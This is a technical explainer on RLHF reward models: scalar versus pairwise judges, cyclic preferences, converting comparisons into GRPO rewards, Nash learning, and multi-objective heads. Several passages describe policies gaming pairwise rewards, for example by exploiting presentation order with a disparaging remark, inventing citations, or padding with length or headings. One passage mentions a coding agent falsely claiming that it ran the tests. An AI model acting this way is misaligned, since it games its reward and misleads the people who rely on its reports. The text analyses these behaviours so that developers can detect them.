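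A scalar reward cannot produce a cycle, since that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Conversely, if the preferences contain no cycles, they can be reproduced by setting each response's reward to the number of other responses it beats. If A beats B, then A must also beat everything that B beats. A therefore has all of B's wins plus the win over B, so its reward is higher. In practice, checking groups of three is enough, because the paper also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

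The theorem covers only the order of the responses, not the size of each majority. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. There is no cycle, so a reward function can rank the responses correctly. But a Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two percentages would predict 69% for A over C, because it adds the two reward gaps. A pairwise judge could learn 60% for all three pairs.

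### Replacing the score with a vector

Zhang and colleagues propose a model that can represent cycles but still processes each response separately. Their General Preference Model replaces the scalar head's single number with a vector for each response. In two dimensions, the score of response i against response j is:

s(i over j) = ⟨R v_i, v_j⟩, where R turns a vector 90 degrees counter-clockwise

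The brackets denote the inner product, and the preference probability is σ(s). In terms of lengths and angles, the score is |v_i| · |v_j| · sin(θ_j − θ_i), so i beats j when v_j lies less than 180 degrees counter-clockwise from v_i. The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses reverses its sign, so the two probabilities for a pair always add up to one and position bias cannot occur.

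This model can fit the three-annotator cycle exactly. Suppose A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, and each vector has a squared length of 0.80. Each response is 120 degrees from the next, counter-clockwise, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.866. The score of A over B is 0.80 × 0.866 = 0.693, or log 2, and its sigmoid is 2/3. B over C and C over A give the same result.

Bradley-Terry is the special case where each response i has the vector (r_i, 1), which makes the score r_i − r_j. With more dimensions, the model sums scores from several independent planes, and with enough planes it can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores. The version used in practice fixes every vector's length at one and weights each plane by a factor that depends on the prompt.

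The model computes a vector for each response before comparing any, so it doesn't have to run the backbone on every pair. But the attention layers never process the two responses together, so the model loses the advantage that Jiang and colleagues wanted from a pairwise judge.

In tests on cyclic data, the General Preference Model scored 100% on all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry models with the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone scored between 50% and 63%. This gap was largely due to the design of the data. Zhang and colleagues took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and built cycles by switching the criterion from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle right, so a scalar model could not have scored above 67%. The datasets were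 small, with 216 to 363 instances. The results show that the model can learn a cycle, but these cycles did not come from labelers comparing whole responses.

On the original RewardBench, the General Preference Model raised average accuracy over Bradley-Terry from 74.9% to 82.3% with the small Gemma backbone and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. These are the best results from four vector sizes, but all four beat Bradley-Terry on both backbones. Each test item is a single pair with a designated better response, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right. The test therefore has no cycles to represent, and the improvement must come from something else, such as easier training with a larger head.

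Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both kinds of model. After three rounds, the policies trained with the General Preference Model had win rates against GPT-4 Turbo 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points higher than those trained with Bradley-Terry. They also wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens compared with 1,969. After a correction for length, their win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower in all four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may reward comprehensive answers, but a learned preference for length would produce the same pattern.

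### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that vectors in a single plane can never represent preferences in which one dominant response beats all the others and the others form a cycle. If the example included a response D that beat A, B and C, their three vectors would all have to lie within 180 degrees counter-clockwise of D's. That is impossible because the three vectors are 120 degrees apart and so surround the origin. The paper also proves that for any fixed number of planes, there is some cycle to which no dominant response can be added.

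Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary scalar reward to the vector score:

s(i over j) = r_i − r_j + (cyclic score of i over j)

If D has a scalar reward of 2, the others have 0 and every vector keeps its squared length of 0.80, the cyclic score can lower D's log-odds against each of the others by at most 0.80, from 2 to 1.2. D therefore beats each of them at least 77% of the time, while A, B and C still form their cycle.

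Huang and colleagues trained all three designs on the same public preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2:

| Backbone | Bradley-Terry (%) | Best General Preference Model (%) | Best Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The General Preference Model's large advantage on the older benchmark has nearly disappeared. The hybrid gains 1.7 points over Bradley-Terry on the small backbone and 0.9 on the larger one, but these gains are hard to attribute to its structure. With Llama and a larger vector, removing the prompt-dependent weighting raised the average to 71.0%, and removing the fixed vector length raised it to 71.3%. Both averages are at least as high as the best full model's.

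The trained model also does not separate the two parts cleanly. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). With a nonzero average, a response's mean cyclic score against the others depends on its own vector, so the cyclic part also ranks responses. The size of the cyclic part therefore does not reliably measure how cyclic the labelers' preferences are.

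*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) defines a measure of distance from a scalar model that does not depend on such a split. The distance is the largest difference between a table of pairwise scores and the closest table in which every entry is the sum of one number for each response. It is zero for Bradley-Terry log-odds and 0.69 for the three-annotator cycle, where no part of the preference fits a scalar score. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the distance is small, two methods of training a policy directly on pairwise preferences end up close to ordinary RLHF.

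A developer can derive scalar scores from a pairwise judge by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Each response's score is the average of its log-odds against every response, counting zero against itself. Subtracting the score differences from the judge's original log-odds leaves the part that a scalar model misses, though this remainder also includes the judge's own errors.

### How often real preferences are cyclic

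None of these papers measures how often labelers' preferences over language model responses form cycles. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu, Long and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible mixtures of these rankings produce a cycle. The simulation treats all mixtures as equally likely, but real labelers tend to agree that some responses are bad.

The paper also proves that if labelers draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits. But the theorem only requires one cycle, and a scalar model could still rank almost every pair correctly if there were a single cycle among hundreds of responses. The paper cites a real-world example of cyclic preferences from a 2001 study, but doesn't report how often cycles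 occur in RLHF data.

Typical preference data can't show how often preferences form cycles. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle, and neither can one labeler's ranking of nine responses. Zhang and colleagues describe a few cycles that they say arise without switching criteria. These come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by AI, but a few selected examples don't show how common such cycles are.

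Measuring how often human preferences form cycles would require several labelers to compare all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. If the responses are equally good and each pair's majority is an independent coin flip, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so 25% of triples would form cycles by chance. The useful figure is therefore the number of cycles beyond what chance would produce, especially among pairs with clear majorities. Until someone reports that figure, the ability to represent cycles is a weak reason to choose a pairwise judge over a scalar head.

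### Judges that reason before the verdict

A generative judge writes out its reasoning before naming the better response. Preference data contains verdicts but usually no reasoning to imitate, so developers train these judges with reinforcement learning. The judge is the policy, and it receives a reward when it picks the response the labeler chose.

Wu and colleagues start with a Qwen3 model trained to give its verdict as a single letter. They then add the word "tie" to the end of the prompt to signal that the model should reason before giving a verdict, and continue training with GRPO. The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, each ending in a verdict. The reward for each analysis is 1 if it follows the required format and names the response the labeler chose, 0 if it names the other response, and −1 if it breaks the format.

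Suppose eight analyses of a pair all have the right format and five reach the correct verdict. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct analysis gets an advantage of about 0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. If all eight reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

The letter training in the first stage raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's score on JudgeBench, a set of hard tasks with objectively correct answers, from 55.1% to 69.4%. Without this training, the judge often failed to reach a definite verdict.

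The paper's results let readers compare its judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar-head model from the previous section, which uses the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone. They also include BR-RM, a generative judge from 2025 that reasons in several rounds. RM-Bench tests whether a model notices small differences in content and ignores differences in style.

| Model with a Qwen3 8B backbone | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
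|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Letter verdict without reasoning | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Reasoning, then verdict | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| BR-RM | 91.0 | 85.0 | – | – |

Reasoning raised the average score of Wu and colleagues' own judge by 6.6 points. With reasoning, the judge averages only one point more than the scalar head, and that advantage comes entirely from RM-Bench. The scalar head is better on the other two benchmarks. BR-RM shows the same pattern on the two benchmarks where the paper reports results for it. Within RM-Bench, Wu and colleagues found that generative judges generally do better on hard cases and scalar models on easy ones.

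The two models have the same backbone, but the scalar model learned from about 26 million curated pairs and the reasoning judge from 20,000, so the comparison cannot show which design is better with equal data. It does suggest that reasoning can compensate for having far fewer labels, though the judge must generate a long text for each verdict. Wu and colleagues shorten the output by having the judge reason only when the letter verdict is uncertain, which used 22.5% fewer tokens and left the average at 84.3.

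The reward depends only on the output's format and the final verdict. With two responses to choose from, a judge that guesses is right half the time, so training also reinforces faulty analyses that happen to end in the right verdict. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge's written reasons are sound, and a developer who wants to use them to revise responses or explain decisions has to check them separately.

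## Turning comparisons into rewards for reinforcement learning

PPO and GRPO need a reward for each sampled response, but a pairwise judge returns one number for two responses. If it gives A an 80% chance of beating B, A may be excellent, or A may be poor and B even worse. Comparing A with more responses can distinguish these cases, but the developer has to choose which responses to compare, and that choice can change which one gets the highest reward.

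Suppose a policy writes four answers to one prompt. The judge, averaged over both presentation orders, gives these probabilities that the answer in the row beats the answer in the column:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |

These verdicts contain no cycle. A beats every other answer, B beats C and D, and C beats D.

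### Win probability against a fixed baseline

The simplest conversion compares every sampled response with one baseline response y₀, such as the supervised model's answer to the same prompt:

r(x, y) = P(y beats y₀)

The judge compares each response with only one opponent, the baseline, so a response's reward does not depend on the other samples. The reward also keeps the same meaning throughout training, so if the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the policy has become better at beating the baseline, at least according to the judge.

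When the judge's probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that response y beats the baseline y₀ equal r(y) − r(y₀), where r is the scalar reward. Since r(y₀) is constant for a given prompt, the log-odds preserve the reward differences between responses to that prompt. The probability of winning, however, flattens out near 1. Raising the log-odds by about one point increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but a similar increase starting at 0.95 raises it only to 0.98. A developer can address this by choosing a stronger baseline or using the log-odds as the reward, though log-odds have no upper limit, so one overconfident verdict can dominate an update.

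When the probabilities do not fit Bradley-Terry, the choice of baseline affects the ranking. With D as the baseline, C gets the highest reward (0.9), followed by A (0.7) and B (0.6), although A and B both beat C directly. With A as the baseline, B gets the lowest reward among B, C and D. Averaging over opponents drawn from a fixed policy makes the reward depend less on the peculiarities of any one answer.

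In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a baseline that improves along with the policy. This baseline, or anchor, is the answer the current policy writes when it always picks the most probable next token. They point out that comparisons with an anchor measure how far each sample beats it but make it harder to tell two samples apart.

### Average win rate within a group

GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so the developer can use them as one another's opponents. In a group of K responses, the reward of response i is its average probability of beating the others:

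w(i) = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ P(i beats j), summed over every j other than i

In the example, A's win rate is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.70. The four win rates average 0.50 and have a standard deviation of 0.155. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation to get the advantages. The last two columns repeat the calculation without D:

| Response | Win rate | Advantage | Win rate without D | Advantage without D |
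|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.70 | 1.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.35 | −1.02 |
| D | 0.27 | −1.51 | – | – |

When the group includes D, C ranks above B and the update makes C more probable. Removing D puts B above C, and the update then makes C less probable, even though B, C and the judge's assessments of them are unchanged. C ranked higher because of one lopsided win over D, so its reward depended on whether the policy happened to sample D.

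This reversal cannot happen under a Bradley-Terry model, where a response with a higher score has a better chance against every opponent and therefore a higher win rate in any group. Counting any probability above 0.5 as a full win also prevents the reversal in this example. A then has three wins, B two, C one and D none, and removing D doesn't change the order of the others. But this thresholding treats a 51% verdict like a 99% one, and if the verdicts form a cycle, the ranking can still depend on which other responses are in the group.

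In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used thresholded win rates to train image generators, in response to a problem with scalar rewards that they call illusory advantage. When a reward model gives similar images nearly equal scores, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. In their runs with scalar rewards, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. They argue that win rates help by spreading out between 0 and 1.

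GRPO rescales every group to the same standard deviation, so spreading out the rewards cannot be the whole explanation. Without ties or cycles, thresholded win rates give any group of four the advantages 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however similar the responses are. But win rates do stop one extreme score from dominating a group, and a judge may order close pairs more accurately than a scalar model. A developer who wants near-ties to produce small updates can keep the probabilities instead of thresholding them, subtract 0.5 and skip dividing by the standard deviation.

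The average win rate in a group is always 0.5, because whatever one response gains in a comparison, the other loses. The average training reward therefore stays flat even if the policy improves greatly, and the developer needs a fixed baseline or outside evaluation to see progress.

When the group's average reward is constant, it is not obvious what GRPO maximizes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation. It shows that the subtraction changes the objective whenever rewards depend on the group. If the reward includes a diversity bonus, the subtraction weakens or cancels it. If the rewards are win rates within a group of K responses, the expected total for the other responses is K/2 minus the response's own expected win rate, so the subtraction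 only rescales the update. On average, a response becomes more probable if it beats what the current policy usually writes.

### Tournaments

Comparing every pair becomes expensive in large groups, so some developers run a tournament instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues rank N responses from 0 (the best) to N − 1 and set the reward to

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

For a group of four responses, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO then standardises as usual. Like thresholding, the ranking discards how much each response won by.

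In a single-elimination tournament, the draw also affects the rewards. Suppose the stronger response wins every match. If A meets B in the first round, B finishes third on the tie-break and gets a reward of 1/3. If B meets C first, B reaches the final and gets 2/3. To reduce this effect, ArenaRL first compares every response with the anchor and uses the results to seed the draw. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, so strong responses are less likely to eliminate each other early. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same seeding and reward formula for multi-step agents.

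Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained travel-planning agents with five ways of ranking groups of eight. Two proprietary models then compared the agents' plans with reference plans:

| Ranking method | Average win rate against reference plans (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 27.8 |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 30.2 |
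| Seeded single elimination | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 32.9 |

Every method clearly improved on the starting policy, but the differences between methods are less certain. With 250 test queries, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the gap between the anchor and all pairs could be due to chance. The result does suggest that a seeded tournament works nearly as well as comparing all pairs.

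### Choosing pairs for direct preference training

A developer can also avoid the conversion by training the policy directly on pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when this goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

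L = −log σ(β · log(π(y_c|x) / π₀(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x) / π₀(y_r|x)))

The judge only has to label which sampled response is chosen (y_c) and which is rejected (y_r). The SLiC-HF experiment in the previous section used its judge in much the same way, but with a different loss.

The developer still has to choose the pairs. In the example, A has the highest win rate and D the lowest. The judge is more confident that C beats D than that A beats D, but training on C and D would make C more probable relative to D even though C loses to both A and B. Training on A and B would teach the policy to prefer A, the best answer, to B, the answer A beats most clearly. A wide gap makes the label more likely to be correct, but a narrow gap between two good answers can teach the policy a finer distinction if the label is correct.

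Zhang and colleagues note that DPO also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the preferences form a cycle, the policy's probability ratios cannot fit all of them, for the same reason scalar scores cannot.

### Nash learning and self-play

Game theory offers an objective that still makes sense when preferences are cyclic. Let P(π beats π′) be the probability that a response drawn from policy π beats one drawn from policy π′. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

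maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

A policy has a 1/2 chance of beating a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a higher win rate against every opponent. The minimax theorem implies that there is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium. In practice, the objective also includes KL penalties for both policies.

In the three-annotator cycle from the previous section, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. A policy that always answers A loses to C two thirds of the time. No policy can beat one that chooses each response with probability 1/3, since any response wins against it with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2. In the group of four, always answering A is the equilibrium because A beats every alternative.

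Liu, Long and colleagues prove a general rule that covers these examples. It applies when no pair is evenly split and the KL penalties shrink to zero. If one response beats all the others, the only equilibrium in Nash learning is to always give that response, even if the others form a cycle among themselves. Otherwise the policy must mix at least three responses. In one of the paper's examples, a response that wins between 51% and 53% of its comparisons receives all the probability.

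Self-play is a practical way to look for the equilibrium. The policy samples several responses, the judge compares them, and training raises the probability of those that beat the current policy's samples. SPPO uses the average win rate as the reward, while General Preference Optimization, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the average log-odds of winning. In both, the ideal update multiplies a response's probability by exp(reward/β).

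After T rounds of General Preference Optimization, the average of all the policies is guaranteed to be within a constant times 1/√T of the equilibrium. This requires that the policy can match each ideal update exactly, that the log-odds stay within fixed limits, and that β grows in proportion to √T. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, but the experiments ran for only three rounds.

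The guarantee also applies to the average policy, while developers usually deploy the latest one. This matters when preferences are cyclic. If the policy mostly answers A, then C has the highest win rate and becomes more common. B then has the highest win rate, followed by A again. The latest policy can keep cycling through the three answers while the average settles near the equilibrium.

### When the judge is wrong

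The game's guarantees apply to the judge's preferences. Suppose the judge's probability for every pair is within ε of the true share of people who prefer the first response. An equilibrium policy under the judge then wins at least 1/2 − ε of human comparisons against any other policy. If ε is 0.05, no other policy can beat it more than 55% of the time.

Benchmark accuracy does not establish such a limit, because it is an average over a fixed set of responses and the limit has to hold for every response a policy could write. If the judge prefers some odd text to every other response, then by the theorem of Liu, Long and colleagues, always writing that text is the unique equilibrium of the judge's game. Solving the game perfectly would then produce reward hacking, and only the KL penalties or an incomplete search would prevent it.

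### IRPM: learning single scores from pairs

A developer can use comparisons only to train the reward model, then score each response on its own during policy training. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model that reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. People have not supplied such scores, so the model learns from ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

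For each preference pair, the model writes four critiques of the chosen response and four of the rejected one, each with a score. A critique of the chosen response earns a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score by a margin, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected response earns 1 if its score is below the chosen response's average by the same margin, and −1 otherwise. A badly formatted output loses 0.5. GRPO then standardises the rewards across the four critiques of each response.

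Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 7, 8, 5.5 and 7.5, and the rejected one gets 5, 6, 7.5 and 5.5. The averages are 7 and 6. With a margin of zero, the chosen response's 5.5 and the rejected response's 7.5 each get a reward of −1, and the other six scores each get 1. Training then makes the critiques that led to the two penalized scores less probable. When the reward was instead the sigmoid of the score gap, training collapsed because the model kept widening the gap after it had the order right.

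Song and colleagues compared three designs with the same Qwen3 32B backbone and about 21,000 human-labelled pairs:

| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scalar head | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise generative judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM nearly matches the pairwise judge on average, though the two have different strengths. Both beat the scalar head by more than five points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing a critique rather than from comparing two responses directly. In an ablation with an 8B backbone, removing the critique lowered IRPM's average from 74.0% to 71.6%, which partly supports this explanation.

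The scores are fairly coarse. Across four benchmarks, the 32B model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs, and GRPO cannot distinguish tied responses. Averaging eight scores per response cut ties to 0.47% and raised average accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%, but used eight times as much compute for scoring. Training also compares scores only between responses to the same prompt. The written scoring guide encourages the model to use a 7 consistently across prompts, but the preference data does not enforce this.

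In a timing test with the same backbone and hardware, training the reward model and the policy took a total of 129 hours with IRPM, 168 with the pairwise judge RM-R1 and 59 with a scalar head. IRPM took longer to train than RM-R1, but it saved more than that extra time during policy training.

### Do pairwise rewards train better policies?

A fair test would change only the reward design and keep the reward model's backbone, its training data and the policy algorithm the same, but most published comparisons also change other things.

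Song and colleagues used each of several reward models to train a Qwen2.5 7B policy that started at 47.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Training with IRPM raised the policy's score to 54.0%, more than training with either a Skywork scalar model or a pairwise judge called RRM. When four IRPM scores were averaged for each response, the policy reached 56.6%, which also beat the result with RM-R1. But the reward models had different backbones and were trained on between 21,000 and 420,000 examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from scoring responses singly or in pairs.

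ArenaRL reports a larger advantage for comparisons. Its travel-planning agent won 41.8% of comparisons with the reference plans, while an agent trained by GRPO with single-response scores won 16.4%, no higher than before reinforcement learning. Both training methods used the same judge model and scoring guide, but the pairwise judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the single-response judge read only the final answer. The extra information could account for some of the difference.

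The policy experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, is the closest to a matched test. In its final results, the General Preference Model led Bradley-Terry before a correction for length and trailed it afterward. The experiment combined two reward model sizes with two training algorithms, and the difference in answer length grew from round to round in all four combinations. After the length correction, the General Preference Model led only twice, both times in the first round. This suggests that the policies increasingly exploited a preference for length. The experiment does not settle the question for ordinary pairwise judges, because the General Preference Model processes each response separately.

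### How policies exploit pairwise rewards

Presentation order mostly adds noise if the developer randomises it, because the policy cannot control where its response appears. The noise can be severe. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, found that Qwen3.5 9B gave inconsistent verdicts on 54.7% of pairs when the order changed, even though its accuracy was similar in both orders.

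If the judge is always given the baseline first and the policy's response second, the policy can exploit that order. It could learn to open with a remark such as "the answer above misses the point", which might sway the judge without improving the answer. Judging each pair in both orders weakens this trick, because the remark makes no sense when the policy's response comes first. A growing gap between the policy's rewards in the two positions would be a warning sign.

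A fixed baseline allows another kind of exploitation. If the baseline answers never cite sources, the policy may learn to win by adding citations, whether or not the sources exist. This will raise its win rate against the baseline, but not necessarily against other opponents. C's 90% chance of beating D is the same kind of narrow success. It helps to change the baseline regularly and to test the policy against models it never faced in training.

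Scoring each answer by its win rate against other answers to the same prompt avoids dependence on one baseline, but it can hide a flaw that all the answers share. If all four answers in a group contain an invented citation, none loses a comparison because of it, so the reward doesn't train the policy to stop inventing citations. The average win rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.5 with or without the shared flaw.

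Persuasive formatting can affect any of these conversions. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which builds rewards for long reports from tournaments, lists verbosity and length among the known biases of language model judges. Thresholding can make a small, consistent bias worse, although Wang and colleagues describe win rates as robust to small biases. Suppose four answers are equally good, one has headings, and the judge gives that answer a 52% chance against each of the others. Its average win probability is 0.52, compared with 0.493 for the others. With thresholded verdicts, it wins every comparison and gets a reward of 1, while the others average 1/3. Even if the developer keeps the original probabilities, dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect and gives the answer with headings an advantage of 1.73. Over thousands of prompts, either method would teach the policy to add headings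 whether or not they help.

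## Training separate heads for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

When a policy's reward rises, neither a scalar head nor a pairwise judge shows whether the answers became more accurate, safer or merely longer. Separate heads can help distinguish these changes, and developers most often name helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the attributes to score. Whether a head measures the attribute it is named after depends mostly on its training labels.

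### Comparisons and ratings

Annotators can compare two responses on one objective at a time. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains about 161,000 comparisons in two parts, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Each pair has a label for only one objective, so the data doesn't show which response in a harmlessness pair people would have found more helpful.

Annotators can also rate a single response on several attributes, as they did for HelpSteer, a dataset from Nvidia. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators in the United States rated about 35,000 examples. They scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A successor, HelpSteer2, has about 20,000 examples rated on the same five attributes. Neither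 dataset has ratings for harmlessness or honesty.

Ratings show how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another, which most comparison data leaves out, but annotators use rating scales inconsistently. An annotator's tendency to give high marks adds noise to the ratings, whereas it cancels out when the same annotator compares two responses.

Some attributes are much easier to judge than others. Annotators can judge verbosity and coherence by reading the response. Judging helpfulness requires understanding what the user wanted, and judging harmlessness also requires a rule about what is acceptable, since two careful annotators may disagree about whether to answer a question on picking locks. Checking correctness often requires research. In the Skywork experiment described earlier, annotators' checks improved the reward model far more when the annotators had notes, guidelines and search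 tools.

Narrow yes-or-no questions can reduce the number of labels needed to train a reward model. In *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), experts judged questions that a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper, marking whether each one took real thought to answer, cited specific evidence from the paper and addressed its actual content. With only 572 annotated examples, three heads on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model predicted these judgments with an average accuracy of 72%. Training the underlying model as well raised this to 73%. GPT-5, which was not trained on the task, reached 53%.

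### Why honesty is hard to label

A model is honest if its assertions match what it internally represents as true, but annotators can see only the assertions. For this reason, the InstructGPT team measured truthfulness instead, and other developers also use substitutes. In UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI-rated responses mentioned earlier, GPT-4 rated honesty by following a rubric. A head trained on these ratings predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give a response.

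The most common substitute for measuring honesty is measuring correctness. This penalises a model for repeating a widespread error from its training data, even though that isn't dishonest. It also gives a full score to a model that guesses a date, presents it as certain and happens to be right.

Factual support is easier to check, because the annotator only has to decide whether a given source backs each claim. But the source may be wrong, and a response can pass by repeating true sentences from the source while leaving out the one that reverses their meaning.

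Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. This is a property of many answers together, so a reward for one answer needs a scoring rule. A common choice is the Brier score, which deducts (p − o)², where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected deduction is

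q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The derivative of the expected deduction with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected deduction is lowest when the stated confidence p equals the true probability q. A claim made with 90% confidence loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The rule works only for claims that someone can check, and it scores only the stated confidence. A model could be perfectly calibrated on every fact it mentions and still mislead the user through its choice of facts.

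Dishonesty is easier to label when it concerns an agent's own actions. If a coding agent claims that it ran the tests, an annotator can check the claim against a log. An annotator who reads only the final message would miss the lie, so the label depends on what the annotator can see. Developers can avoid much confusion by naming each head after its label, such as "correctness, checked with search" or "claims about actions, checked against logs".

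### Three ways to arrange the objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, give an example in which a user asks for an email address, and one response provides it while the other refuses. A reward model trained for helpfulness scores the first response higher. One trained for harmlessness scores the refusal higher because it treats the request as a breach of privacy.

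Suppose a dataset contains this pair twice, once with each label. A model with a single score can't fit both labels. Its loss is lowest when the two responses get equal scores, and the average loss is then 0.69, the same as guessing. With two heads, the helpfulness head can score the first response higher while the harmlessness head scores the second higher.

Developers can train a separate model for each objective, put several heads on one backbone, or mix all the labels and train a single score. The backbone in the second design can be trainable or frozen:

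| Structure | Backbone runs per response | How to change priorities later | Where objectives can interfere in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | One per objective | Reweight the scores | Nowhere |
| Several heads, trained backbone | One | Reweight the scores | In the backbone |
| Several heads, frozen backbone | One | Reweight the scores | Nowhere, but heads can use only existing features |
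| One mixed score | One | Retrain on a different mixture | In the backbone and the head |

Extra heads add very few parameters. Five linear heads on Llama 3.1 8B have about 20,000 in total, whereas five separate models would have about 40 billion.

Each head k computes its own score r_k from the shared hidden state. Heads trained on ratings use the squared error:

L = Σ m_k · (r_k − a_k)²

Here a_k is the annotator's rating for attribute k, and m_k is 1 if the response has that rating and 0 otherwise. Suppose a response has ratings of 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness but none for safety. If the heads predict 2.5, 4.5 and 1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the safety head's prediction has no effect.

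Heads trained on comparisons use the Bradley-Terry loss, with the same rule for missing labels:

L = −Σ m_k · log σ(r_k(chosen) − r_k(rejected))

Each objective has its own chosen and rejected response, so they can switch places from one head to another, as in the email example.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues needed the rule for missing labels because they combined eight datasets that each covered only a few of the 19 attributes. Filling the gaps with zeros would have trained the safety head to score every HelpSteer response as unsafe. They rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1 and converted safe labels to 1 and unsafe labels to 0. They kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as separate objectives because human annotators had rated correctness and GPT-4 had rated truthfulness, using different rubrics.

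They also froze the backbone, so each head became an independent linear regression that a CPU could solve. With a trainable backbone, UltraFeedback, which has about seven times as many examples as HelpSteer, would have far more influence on the shared features unless the developer sampled the datasets evenly.

The two losses also produce scores with different meanings. A comparison head has the arbitrary zero point described earlier, while a rating head's scale comes from the annotators. A predicted 3 for correctness should therefore mean roughly the same thing on any prompt. But squared error is lowest when the head predicts the average rating, so a response that half the annotators rate 0 and half rate 4 has the same target as one that everyone rates 2.

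### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova measured the effect of using one score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness part, and on both together. They used six small backbones, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, and repeated each run with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models.

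The mixed models were less accurate on held-out HH-RLHF pairs. With the smallest SmolLM2 backbone (135 million parameters), the two single-objective models averaged 70.5%, each tested on its own kind of pair, while the mixed model scored 64.4%. The gap fell from 6 points to 4 with 360 million parameters and to 1 with 1.7 billion. In the GPT-2 family, however, the largest backbone had the widest gap, at about 6 points. The SmolLM2 trend may mean that the conflict mostly affects models much smaller than those developers use today, but three sizes are too few to establish this.

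Average accuracy on some of the benchmark tests shows what each kind of model learned:

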